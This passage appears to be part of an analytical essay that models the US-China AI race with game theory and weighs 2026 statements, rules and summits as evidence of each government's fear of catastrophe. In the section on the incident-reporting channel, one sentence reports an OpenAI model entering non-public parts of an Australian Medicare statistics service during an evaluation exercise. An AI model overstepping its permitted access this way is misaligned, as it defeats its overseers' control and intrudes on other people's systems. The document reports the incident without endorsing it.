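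Domestic policy may avoid this problem. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises research by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, who argue that domestic choices are often better than measures such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals. Domestic choices can indicate a state's intentions abroad without leaving it open to exploitation. Gorbachev's reforms are a plausible example. In 1986, a year before the missile treaty, he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and the United States could not have gained a military advantage from the release.

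An AI safety law could work in the same way if it guarded against accidents at home that had nothing to do with the race. Suppose such a law is worth five times a state's catastrophic-risk belief, which makes it worth 1 at a belief of 20 percent and 0.25 at 5 percent. If passing it wins a matching rival's trust, only the more fearful state will pass it when its cost is between

**1.25 − p and 3 − 2p**

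At a prior of 0.9, this range runs from 0.35 to 1.2. The range for a sunk cost with no domestic benefit would be 0.1 to 0.2, and it would shrink to nothing as the prior approached 1. The range for the law never disappears, because the fearful state wants the law even if its rival ignores it. Two states that deeply distrust each other could therefore start with laws of this kind and take riskier steps later.

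The law has to meet two conditions that are in tension. It must not slow the state's most advanced projects, because that would expose the state to exploitation just as a lone pause would. Governments that fear accidents at home must also tend to fear a catastrophe from racing. A government might strictly regulate AI in hospitals and power stations because its voters demand it, yet still think the risk of losing control of advanced AI is negligible.

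## Learning a rival's beliefs from its conduct

A government can learn about a rival that sends no deliberate signal by watching whether it speeds up or slows down. The inference depends on what a concerned state would have done in the rival's place. Racing is strong evidence that the rival is a committed racer if a concerned state would have paused, but no evidence if a concerned state would have raced too.

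The table applies this to the two-type examples. It gives the probability that a rival that races is a committed racer, assuming that matching types pause whenever an equilibrium allows it and yielding types follow the symmetric equilibrium.

| Prior | After seeing racing: assurance | After seeing racing: chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

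At a prior of 0.5, every matching type races, so an observer learns nothing about a rival's beliefs from seeing it race. In chicken, every yielding type pauses at that prior, so a rival that races cannot be a yielding type.

### Suspicion without bias

When one side in an arms race builds more weapons, the other often becomes more suspicious of it, and many writers have attributed this to psychological bias. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Andrew Kydd showed that suspicion can also grow between rational states. Acharya and Ramsay know of no formal treatment of incomplete information in the security dilemma before Kydd's.

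In Kydd's model, each of two states is either greedy or security-seeking. Each begins with some private intelligence about the other, which is right more often than wrong, and neither knows what the other has learned. A security seeker may therefore be trusting or fearful, and its rival can't tell which. The states choose whether to build weapons, see each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. In one equilibrium, only trusting security seekers refrain from building. A buildup is then evidence of greed but not proof, because fearful security seekers build too.

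In the assurance version of the AI race, for example, suppose each state initially sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is a committed racer, and its intelligence about the rival is right 80 percent of the time. A matching type that gets a reassuring report lowers its estimate to 6 percent and pauses, while one that gets an alarming report raises its estimate to 50 percent and races. If the rival then races, the first state's estimate rises to 24 percent and the second's to 83 percent. Both are right to become more suspicious, because a rival that was a matching type with a reassuring report would have paused.

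Suspicion can also fade. When a trusting matching type meets a fearful one, the trusting state's pause proves that it is not a committed racer, so the fearful state has no reason to keep racing. The trusting state now puts the chance that its rival is a committed racer at 24 percent, which is still below its threshold of one-third, so it can pause again.

Kydd found that weak states, and states that face high costs from arms races and war, are especially likely to show they mean no harm by not building arms. The finding about costs carries over easily to AI. A matching type that put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent instead of 20 would pause even after an alarming report, because it races only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. If every matching type were like this, racing would prove that a rival was a committed racer. The finding about weak states is less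 likely to carry over, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues the weaker state is the one that races, to catch up.

### How often two cautious states end up racing

In his 2005 book, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals of suspicion, in which both sides are security seekers, should make up a small share of observed conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. He applied this to the Cold War, which he thought pitted a security-minded and initially trusting United States against a Soviet Union that might have been expansionist.

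The example above gives a similar result. Two matching types both race only if both receive false alarms, which happens in 4 percent of their meetings. These cases make up 8 percent of all mutual races, and the share falls to 2 percent if intelligence is right 90 percent of the time. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, by contrast, nearly all races are tragic, because states have no intelligence about each other and so cannot tell a harmless rival from a dangerous one.

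### A pause that looks like racing

In the example, each state sees correctly what the other has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop this assumption and distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, such as whether it fears a catastrophe. Misperception is an imperfect view of the rival's actions, as when a government mistakes the rival's pause for racing. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how trusting it now is, as when a government that paused doesn't know its rival thinks it raced.

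They see this kind of misunderstanding in the dispute over Taiwan. Most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

In their sequential game, one state moves first and the other responds to what it sees. It always recognises racing, but it mistakes a pause for racing with probability π. Suppose π is 0.1 and the prior is 0.2. If the second state thinks it sees racing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is a committed racer:

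**0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71**

The 0.2 stands for committed racers, who always race, and the 0.8 × 0.1 for matching types whose pause the second state misreads. A single misreading raises the second state's estimate that its rival is a committed racer from 20 to 71 percent, so it races and beats a rival that paused in good faith. If states misread only 1 percent of pauses, these errors would be rarer, but each would raise the estimate to 96 percent.

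The first state knows that this may happen. It still pauses if its own doubt about the second is no greater than

**1 − l / ((1 − π)(1 + l))**

where l is the loss from pausing alone on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's scale, which is 1 in the assurance example. The limit is then 44 percent, higher than the one-third that applies when both states choose at once. A state that moves first cannot gain by racing alone, because its rival will see it race and do the same, so it gives up less by pausing. At a prior of 0.4, states that choose simultaneously all race, while a matching type that moves first pauses. This advantage disappears if states misread more than a quarter of pauses.

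### Public errors, private errors and short memories

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat the game, with the two states taking turns to move first. Types never change, and each state cares only about the current round, so neither pauses just to influence later rounds. The outcome between two matching types depends on who knows about the errors.

If both states learn of every error, they eventually pause together for good. Suppose A pauses and B misreads it. B's estimate rises to 71 percent and B races in the next round, but A knows why and thinks no worse of B. A pauses again at its next turn, and B sees this correctly nine times out of ten. Racing never looks like a pause in this model, so one correct observation proves that A is a matching type.

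If errors are private, A sees only that B has raced. A matching B might have misread A's pause in the first round, or A might have misread B's pause in the second. Allowing for both possibilities, A puts the chance that B is a committed racer at

**0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.57**

This is above the 44 percent limit, so A races too. B expected A to race, so it learns nothing from seeing A do so. Both states race in every later round because of an initial error that neither discovers.

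In a third version, each state remembers only its rival's latest opening move. This could describe governments that inherit a hostile relationship without a reliable record of how it began. An error again starts a run of racing, but each further round makes the racing weaker evidence of the rival's type, because an error in any of those rounds could have started it. After four rounds in this example, the estimate has fallen to 42 percent and a matching type tries a pause, beginning a peace that lasts until the next error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to Colombia's civil wars, which stopped and restarted repeatedly between 1851 and a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

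The next table shows what happens in this third version as errors become rarer. A round counts as racing if at least one state races.

| Share of pauses misread | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Rounds with racing, if both are matching types | Share of all racing that involves two matching types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 23% | 29% |
| 5% | 7 | 18% | 24% |
| 1% | 30 | 14% | 20% |
| Close to 0% | Very many | 13% | 19% |

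Cutting errors from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces racing between matching types by less than half, because each conflict lasts longer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that Kydd's prediction holds when the game is played once but not when it is repeated, because tragic conflict between matching types then remains substantial however rare errors become. Most racing in this example still involves a committed racer, so Kydd was right about the majority of cases.

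Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict disappears if initial mistrust falls towards zero along with the errors. They also think international organisations could help greatly by letting states recognise each other's misperceptions. For AI, an inspection body that told each government what the other had observed might therefore help more than a modest improvement in either side's intelligence gathering. A leader can also choose a gesture that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela wearing the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, until then associated with apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup.

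### Progress that a rival cannot see

Governments could easily misread an AI pause, because developers often keep their newest models internal. A state that paused today might keep releasing stronger models for months, since the releases would reflect earlier work. Rivals could also mistake racing for a pause if a state held back its releases while racing in private. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game excludes this second error, but the error is central to Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that see each other's progress only after a delay.

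At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction v of full speed. (Fudenberg and Koh call this g, which has another meaning in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work.) In the simplest case, the hazard rate is constant once either firm gets ahead of safety research, and the cutoffs that divide racing from pacing are:

**(1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α**

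If α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and v is one-half, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. Below 5 percent, both firms do better if both race than if both pace, so nothing can sustain pacing. Above 10 percent, a firm whose rival paces would rather pace too, even if it could race undetected. Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing but would most like to race while its rival paces.

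In this middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race permanently if it sees the other racing, but a long delay in detection lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead before its rival responds. If firms also discount future profits at 30 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay at which they can sustain pacing: about ten months at a hazard of 6 percent, 2.7 years at 7.5 percent, and 6.1 years at 9 percent. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay.

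The delay therefore affects a firm's type as well as what its rival can see. A firm that puts the hazard at 7.5 percent behaves like a matching type if it expects its rival to notice racing within 2.7 years, and like a committed racer otherwise. To predict its conduct, an observer would need to know how soon it expects its rival to notice, as well as how large it believes the hazard is.

### If the firms disagreed about the hazard

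In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms agree about the hazard. Suppose a firm puts the hazard at 9 percent a year but doesn't know its rival's estimate. The rival may agree, or it may put the hazard at 4 percent, in which case it will race whatever the delay. The cautious firm can race from the start, or it can pace and switch to racing once it sees its rival race.

Fudenberg and Koh do not study this case, but their payoffs allow a rough calculation of how much doubt the cautious firm can accept.

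| Delay before a rival's progress becomes visible | Highest prior at which the cautious firm paces |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 6 months | 75% |
| 1 year | 58% |
| 3 years | 23% |
| 6.1 years | 0% |

With no delay, the firm can pace at no risk because it can respond as soon as its rival races, but if the delay is long, it may fall far behind before it learns what kind of rival it has. At a prior of 0.2, the longest delay it will accept is 3.3 years, compared with 6.1 years when it is sure its rival agrees about the hazard.

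In this example, a firm can quickly learn its rival's beliefs from its conduct if the delay in observing that conduct is short. A firm that puts the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent gains nothing by waiting, so it races at once. A rival that still appears to be pacing after the delay is therefore not a committed racer. Early disclosure of internal progress would limit cheating and also let a cautious firm test its rival's beliefs at less risk.

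*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) models nuclear proliferation as repeated choices by states with hidden types. States that fear being left behind also fear setting off an arms race, and this second fear can restrain even aggressive states. Balsgaard offers this restraint as one explanation for why so few countries built nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

In the model, a larger share of pacifist states, which never arm, also makes cooperation less likely. When states choose only once, committed pausers calm the others by making racing less common. But if states can respond to each other, committed pausers also make aggression safer, because an aggressor is less likely to provoke a response. In the AI example, any firm that puts the hazard below 10 percent would likewise race if it knew that its rival would keep pacing regardless. A state that shows great fear of catastrophe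 may therefore also need to show that it would respond to racing.

### Reading a change of speed

A state that fears catastrophe may still race at full speed. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and both firms race while safety research is ahead of their models. A leader may also keep racing when safety research is very far behind, because by pausing it would give up years of growth and still face the danger from its existing models. A speed-up by a trailing state is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to the risk than a speed-up by a leader that could wait without losing much.

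A slowdown is just as hard to interpret. It may show concern, but a chip shortage or a failed training run could slow a rival just as much. Suppose such problems slow 30 percent of committed racers. In the assurance version, where matching types pause, a slowdown then lowers the chance that the rival is a committed racer from a prior of 20 percent to 7 percent. Without involuntary slowdowns, the chance would fall to zero.

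At a prior of 0.5, matching types also race, so no state slows down by choice. If shortages and failures are equally common among all types, seeing a slowdown leaves the estimate at 0.5. A rival's conduct is therefore least informative when distrust is already high enough to make cautious states race.

The cause of a slowdown matters most to a matching type, which will be exposed if its rival speeds up again. Such a government could check whether the slower rival was still buying chips and building data centres, and whether it sped up when supplies recovered. A technical failure needs closer study, because a training run that failed in an alarming way might also have changed the rival's mind about the danger. A yielding type has less reason to investigate, because it will want to race whatever the cause if its rival will be slow for long enough to give it a clear lead.

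Restricting a rival's access to chips makes its conduct harder to interpret. The restrictions may slow the rival down, but the government that imposed them can no longer easily tell whether the rival would have slowed down by choice.

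## What the United States and China have signalled

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had paused the development of advanced AI, so each has to judge how much the other fears catastrophe from statements and smaller measures. A statement or measure is evidence of concern only if a country determined to race would probably have acted differently.

### American statements and measures

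On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

His tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). His administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". In early November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful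 management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump's "hoax" post is weaker evidence that he is a committed racer than it seems. A yielding type gains by sounding unafraid, while a committed racer facing a matching rival would do better to sound worried. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of talk before an arms race, only a state that is not a committed racer sends a hawkish message. Applying that result to the post would be too literal, since Trump was mainly attacking domestic critics of AI and data centres. But the post does little to settle what he would do if China stopped.

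The remark about guardrails is closer to what a matching type would say, because the speaker accepts restraint as long as the rival does not benefit from it. But a committed racer could say the same thing and then reject every proposed guardrail on the grounds that it helped China too much.

The government's measures are harder to interpret. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

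The withdrawal is the closest the United States has come to a costly signal, because the government kept an American company from offering its leading models for almost three weeks. But the company could still train better ones. Governments also use export controls to keep technology from foreigners, so a government committed to racing might have done the same if it feared theft. And a measure can reassure a rival only if the rival can see how it works. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were withholding details of the framework.

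Congress has considered stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A committed racer would be unlikely to accept such a limit, so passing and enforcing one would be good evidence that the United States is concerned about catastrophic risk. A matching type would also hesitate to slow down alone, so rejecting a limit would be only weak evidence of indifference.

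| Item | Kind of evidence | What a committed racer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| "Hoax" post | Cheap talk | Said the same to a yielding rival, but professed concern to a matching one |
| "I don't mind guardrails" | Cheap talk | Said the same |
| Rejection of robust regulation | Cheap talk | Said the same, or endorsed global rules and broken them |
| Super Intelligence Force | Uninformative act | Created a task force too, to win the race |
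| Voluntary testing before release | Uninformative act | Accepted it, because companies can keep training |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Weak costly signal | Probably cut off foreign users and left the models on sale at home |
| Bills in Congress | No signal until one passes | Opposed any limit on the pace of development |

### Chinese statements and measures

Xi Jinping has spoken about the danger more consistently than Trump. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and ensure that AI is "always under human control". To that end, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued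 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Consistency is weak evidence here, because a leader can repeat a statement as easily as make it once. In the Shanghai speech, Xi wanted controls, but he was not preparing his listeners for a pause. He also described AI as a "rare, historic opportunity" and likened it to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. The framework is not binding, but it is slightly better evidence of what the government believes than a summit speech, because it is partly guidance for Chinese developers, and the government has less to gain by frightening them than by frightening Americans.

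China's binding rules do burden developers with extra testing, filtering and delay. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a developer can train a more dangerous model in private without meeting these requirements. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", and a government committed to racing but worried about political control would have written much the same rules.

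Chip purchases are an ambiguous sign of restraint. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that they can buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government preparing to hold back would also buy fewer chips. To tell restraint from a change of supplier, an observer would need to know how many chips China makes and who gets them.

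| Item | Kind of evidence | What a committed racer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's calls for human control | Cheap talk | Said the same, in the hope that the leader would slow down |
| Safety governance framework | Cheap talk, partly for a domestic audience | Published it and left it voluntary |
| Rules for public AI services | Costly, but mostly a sign of political concern | Regulated public services and left training alone |
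| Few orders for American chips | Uninformative act | Built up its own supply too |

### Three summits on AI risk

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement in Beijing to establish shared guardrails. According to The Wire China, American media listed unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools among the planned topics. Of these, unexpected behaviour comes closest to the fear of losing control of AI.

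At the September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it an "AI" dialogue. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on models, but China's public summary did not mention them, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

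Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 declaration by Joe Biden and Xi, which affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

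A government committed to racing could have accepted all of this. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development. Keeping a human in charge of major military operations doesn't slow AI labs either, and a government that thought AI safe enough to race might still not want a machine to start a war. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition.

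The incident channel could become a real signal once the two governments use it. A state that reports a serious failure in one of its own models reveals a weakness and gives its rival an argument for stricter rules. A state committed to racing would prefer to receive such warnings and send none. But EconoTimes found no public definition of a reportable incident, so a government that reported nothing could claim it had no reportable incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise, and nobody outside the two governments can say whether that would have been reportable.

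The meetings should change a cautious observer's mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a concerned government would agree to such talks 90 percent of the time and a committed racer 70 percent of the time. If the observer initially puts the probability that a government is a committed racer at 0.5, one agreement lowers it to 0.44. Three independent agreements would lower it to 0.32, just below the one-third at which the matching type in the assurance example can pause. But the three summits are not independent evidence, because a racer that wants good trade relations, or wants to look responsible, has the same reason to agree each time. The estimate should therefore probably stay much closer to 0.44.

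### Concern or tactic?

The best argument that China is sincerely concerned starts from its form of government. The Communist Party values control highly, and an AI system that nobody could control would threaten the party no matter which country built it. The party already regulates public AI services more tightly than the American government does. Xi has also raised human control of AI with the leader of a country that restricts China's access to chips, and did so while the American president was calling such fears a hoax.

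A sceptical American can explain the same record without assuming that China fears catastrophe. China is behind, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Xi asked for human control of AI in his Shanghai speech, and in the same passage he told countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which in practice means measures such as American chip controls. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets his appearance there as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy.

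Chinese observers have reason to take American concern seriously too. In June, the Commerce Department acted against one of America's strongest AI companies, though doing nothing would have been easier. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also wants to share model-testing methods with China. If those methods helped Chinese developers build better products, the United States would be giving up part of its lead for the sake of safety.

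The sceptical view from Beijing rests on what the American government did around the summits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said after the meeting that American companies needed to keep their lead. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended safety talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. A government could want that information without intending to pause.

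The chip restrictions themselves fit either type, since a committed racer would impose them to win and a matching type would do so for fear of coming second. Their timing may have damaged trust, but it reveals little about how likely the American government thinks a catastrophe is.

To be more convincing, a signal would have to hurt the state that sent it. China could, for example, limit open releases of its strongest models. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes wide adoption of cheap open-source models as China's route to influence in AI. A state committed to racing would be reluctant to give up that influence, although an abrupt end to open releases could also mean that China had begun to hide its progress. The equivalent for the United States would be a limit on its largest training runs that inspectors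 could check, since the leader has the most to lose from stopping first.

### What each side says about the other

Officials in both countries talk more about the rival's ambition than about its fear. Trump has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that the country that leads in AI "wins". In making this argument, he treats China as a committed racer that would keep going if the United States slowed down. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they are used in cyberattacks. American companies complain that Chinese developers copy their models' output to make cheaper products with fewer safeguards, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

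Some American analysts infer China's intentions from its companies. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the American Enterprise Institute answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build it with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement suggests that Alibaba did not expect the Chinese government to stop it soon, but it doesn't show what that government would do if American companies stopped.

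Chinese officials are suspicious of American warnings. In a September essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that this would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. The Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". To Beijing, a plan for both countries to slow down while the leader keeps its advantage looks like a way for the leader to win. Amodei may still be sincere, because a matching type that fears defeat would also want protection against being overtaken.

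Others are more hopeful. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, said in September that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but also unnecessary at that stage. In her view, Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even that.

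Public accusations are poor evidence of what each government privately believes about the other. An American official who wants tighter chip controls has reason to portray China as reckless, and a Chinese official who opposes the controls has reason to call American fears insincere. The two governments could be in the kind of perceptual dilemma Plous described, in which each side wrongly thinks the other wants to win at any cost. But their public statements would look much the same if both were right.

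Opinion polls do not settle the matter. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Chinese official could infer that American voters would support a pause, but respondents were not asked whether the United States should stop if China carried on, and voters do not make the decision.

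### Whose belief counts?

The models in the earlier sections give each state a single belief about catastrophic risk, but influential Americans disagree publicly. The president has called the danger a hoax, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, runs a dialogue about it, members of Congress want to limit the pace of development, and the head of a leading company has asked for a slowdown. Bessent has also voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, though he later played them down. China's leaders disagree less in public, but outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true in private.

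A group's belief can depend on how it makes decisions. Suppose five officials put the risk of catastrophe at 2, 5, 8, 20 and 30 percent. If the state acts on their average, 13 percent, it is a matching type in the assurance version. If the officials vote, the median estimate of 8 percent decides, and the state is a committed racer. A change in procedure could therefore change the state's type even if every official's estimate stayed the same.

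Voting can also produce a choice that does not follow from what most voters believe. Suppose a clear lead is worth 1 and three officials disagree about both the risk and the harm.

| Official | Believed risk | Loss from a catastrophe | Expected payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Third | 20% | 10 | −1 |

Two of the three put the risk at 20 percent, and two count a catastrophe as a loss of 10. Two of the three would also race against a rival that paused, so the state would act as a committed racer. A foreign intelligence service that knew only the majority views on the risk and the loss would wrongly conclude that the state was a matching type.

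It also matters who has the power to stop. A race continues by default as long as companies keep working, while a lasting pause might need the president, Congress and the courts to agree. If each were independently 80 percent likely to agree, all three would agree only 51 percent of the time. A rival would then have to assume a 49 percent chance of facing a state that races regardless, even though each institution was probably concerned. A rival that matches the behavior it expects would race at those odds, but in a game of chicken it would back down, so a government might benefit there from being unable to stop its own companies.

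The models can still be used if we treat a state's type as a prediction of what its institutions would do together, rather than what any one official believes. The prior then covers uncertainty about the state's politics as well as how much it fears catastrophe. On this view, Trump's statements matter because he can block or order a pause, and Amodei's matter mainly if they persuade people who can.

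Such predictions can go out of date quickly. Trump moved from "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails" in about two months, and a new American president will take office in January 2029. If China were a matching type, American restraint would reassure it only if it thought the United States was unlikely to become a committed racer later. Xi has no term limit, so American officials may have less reason to worry about a change of leader in China, but they also have fewer ways to find out what Xi believes.
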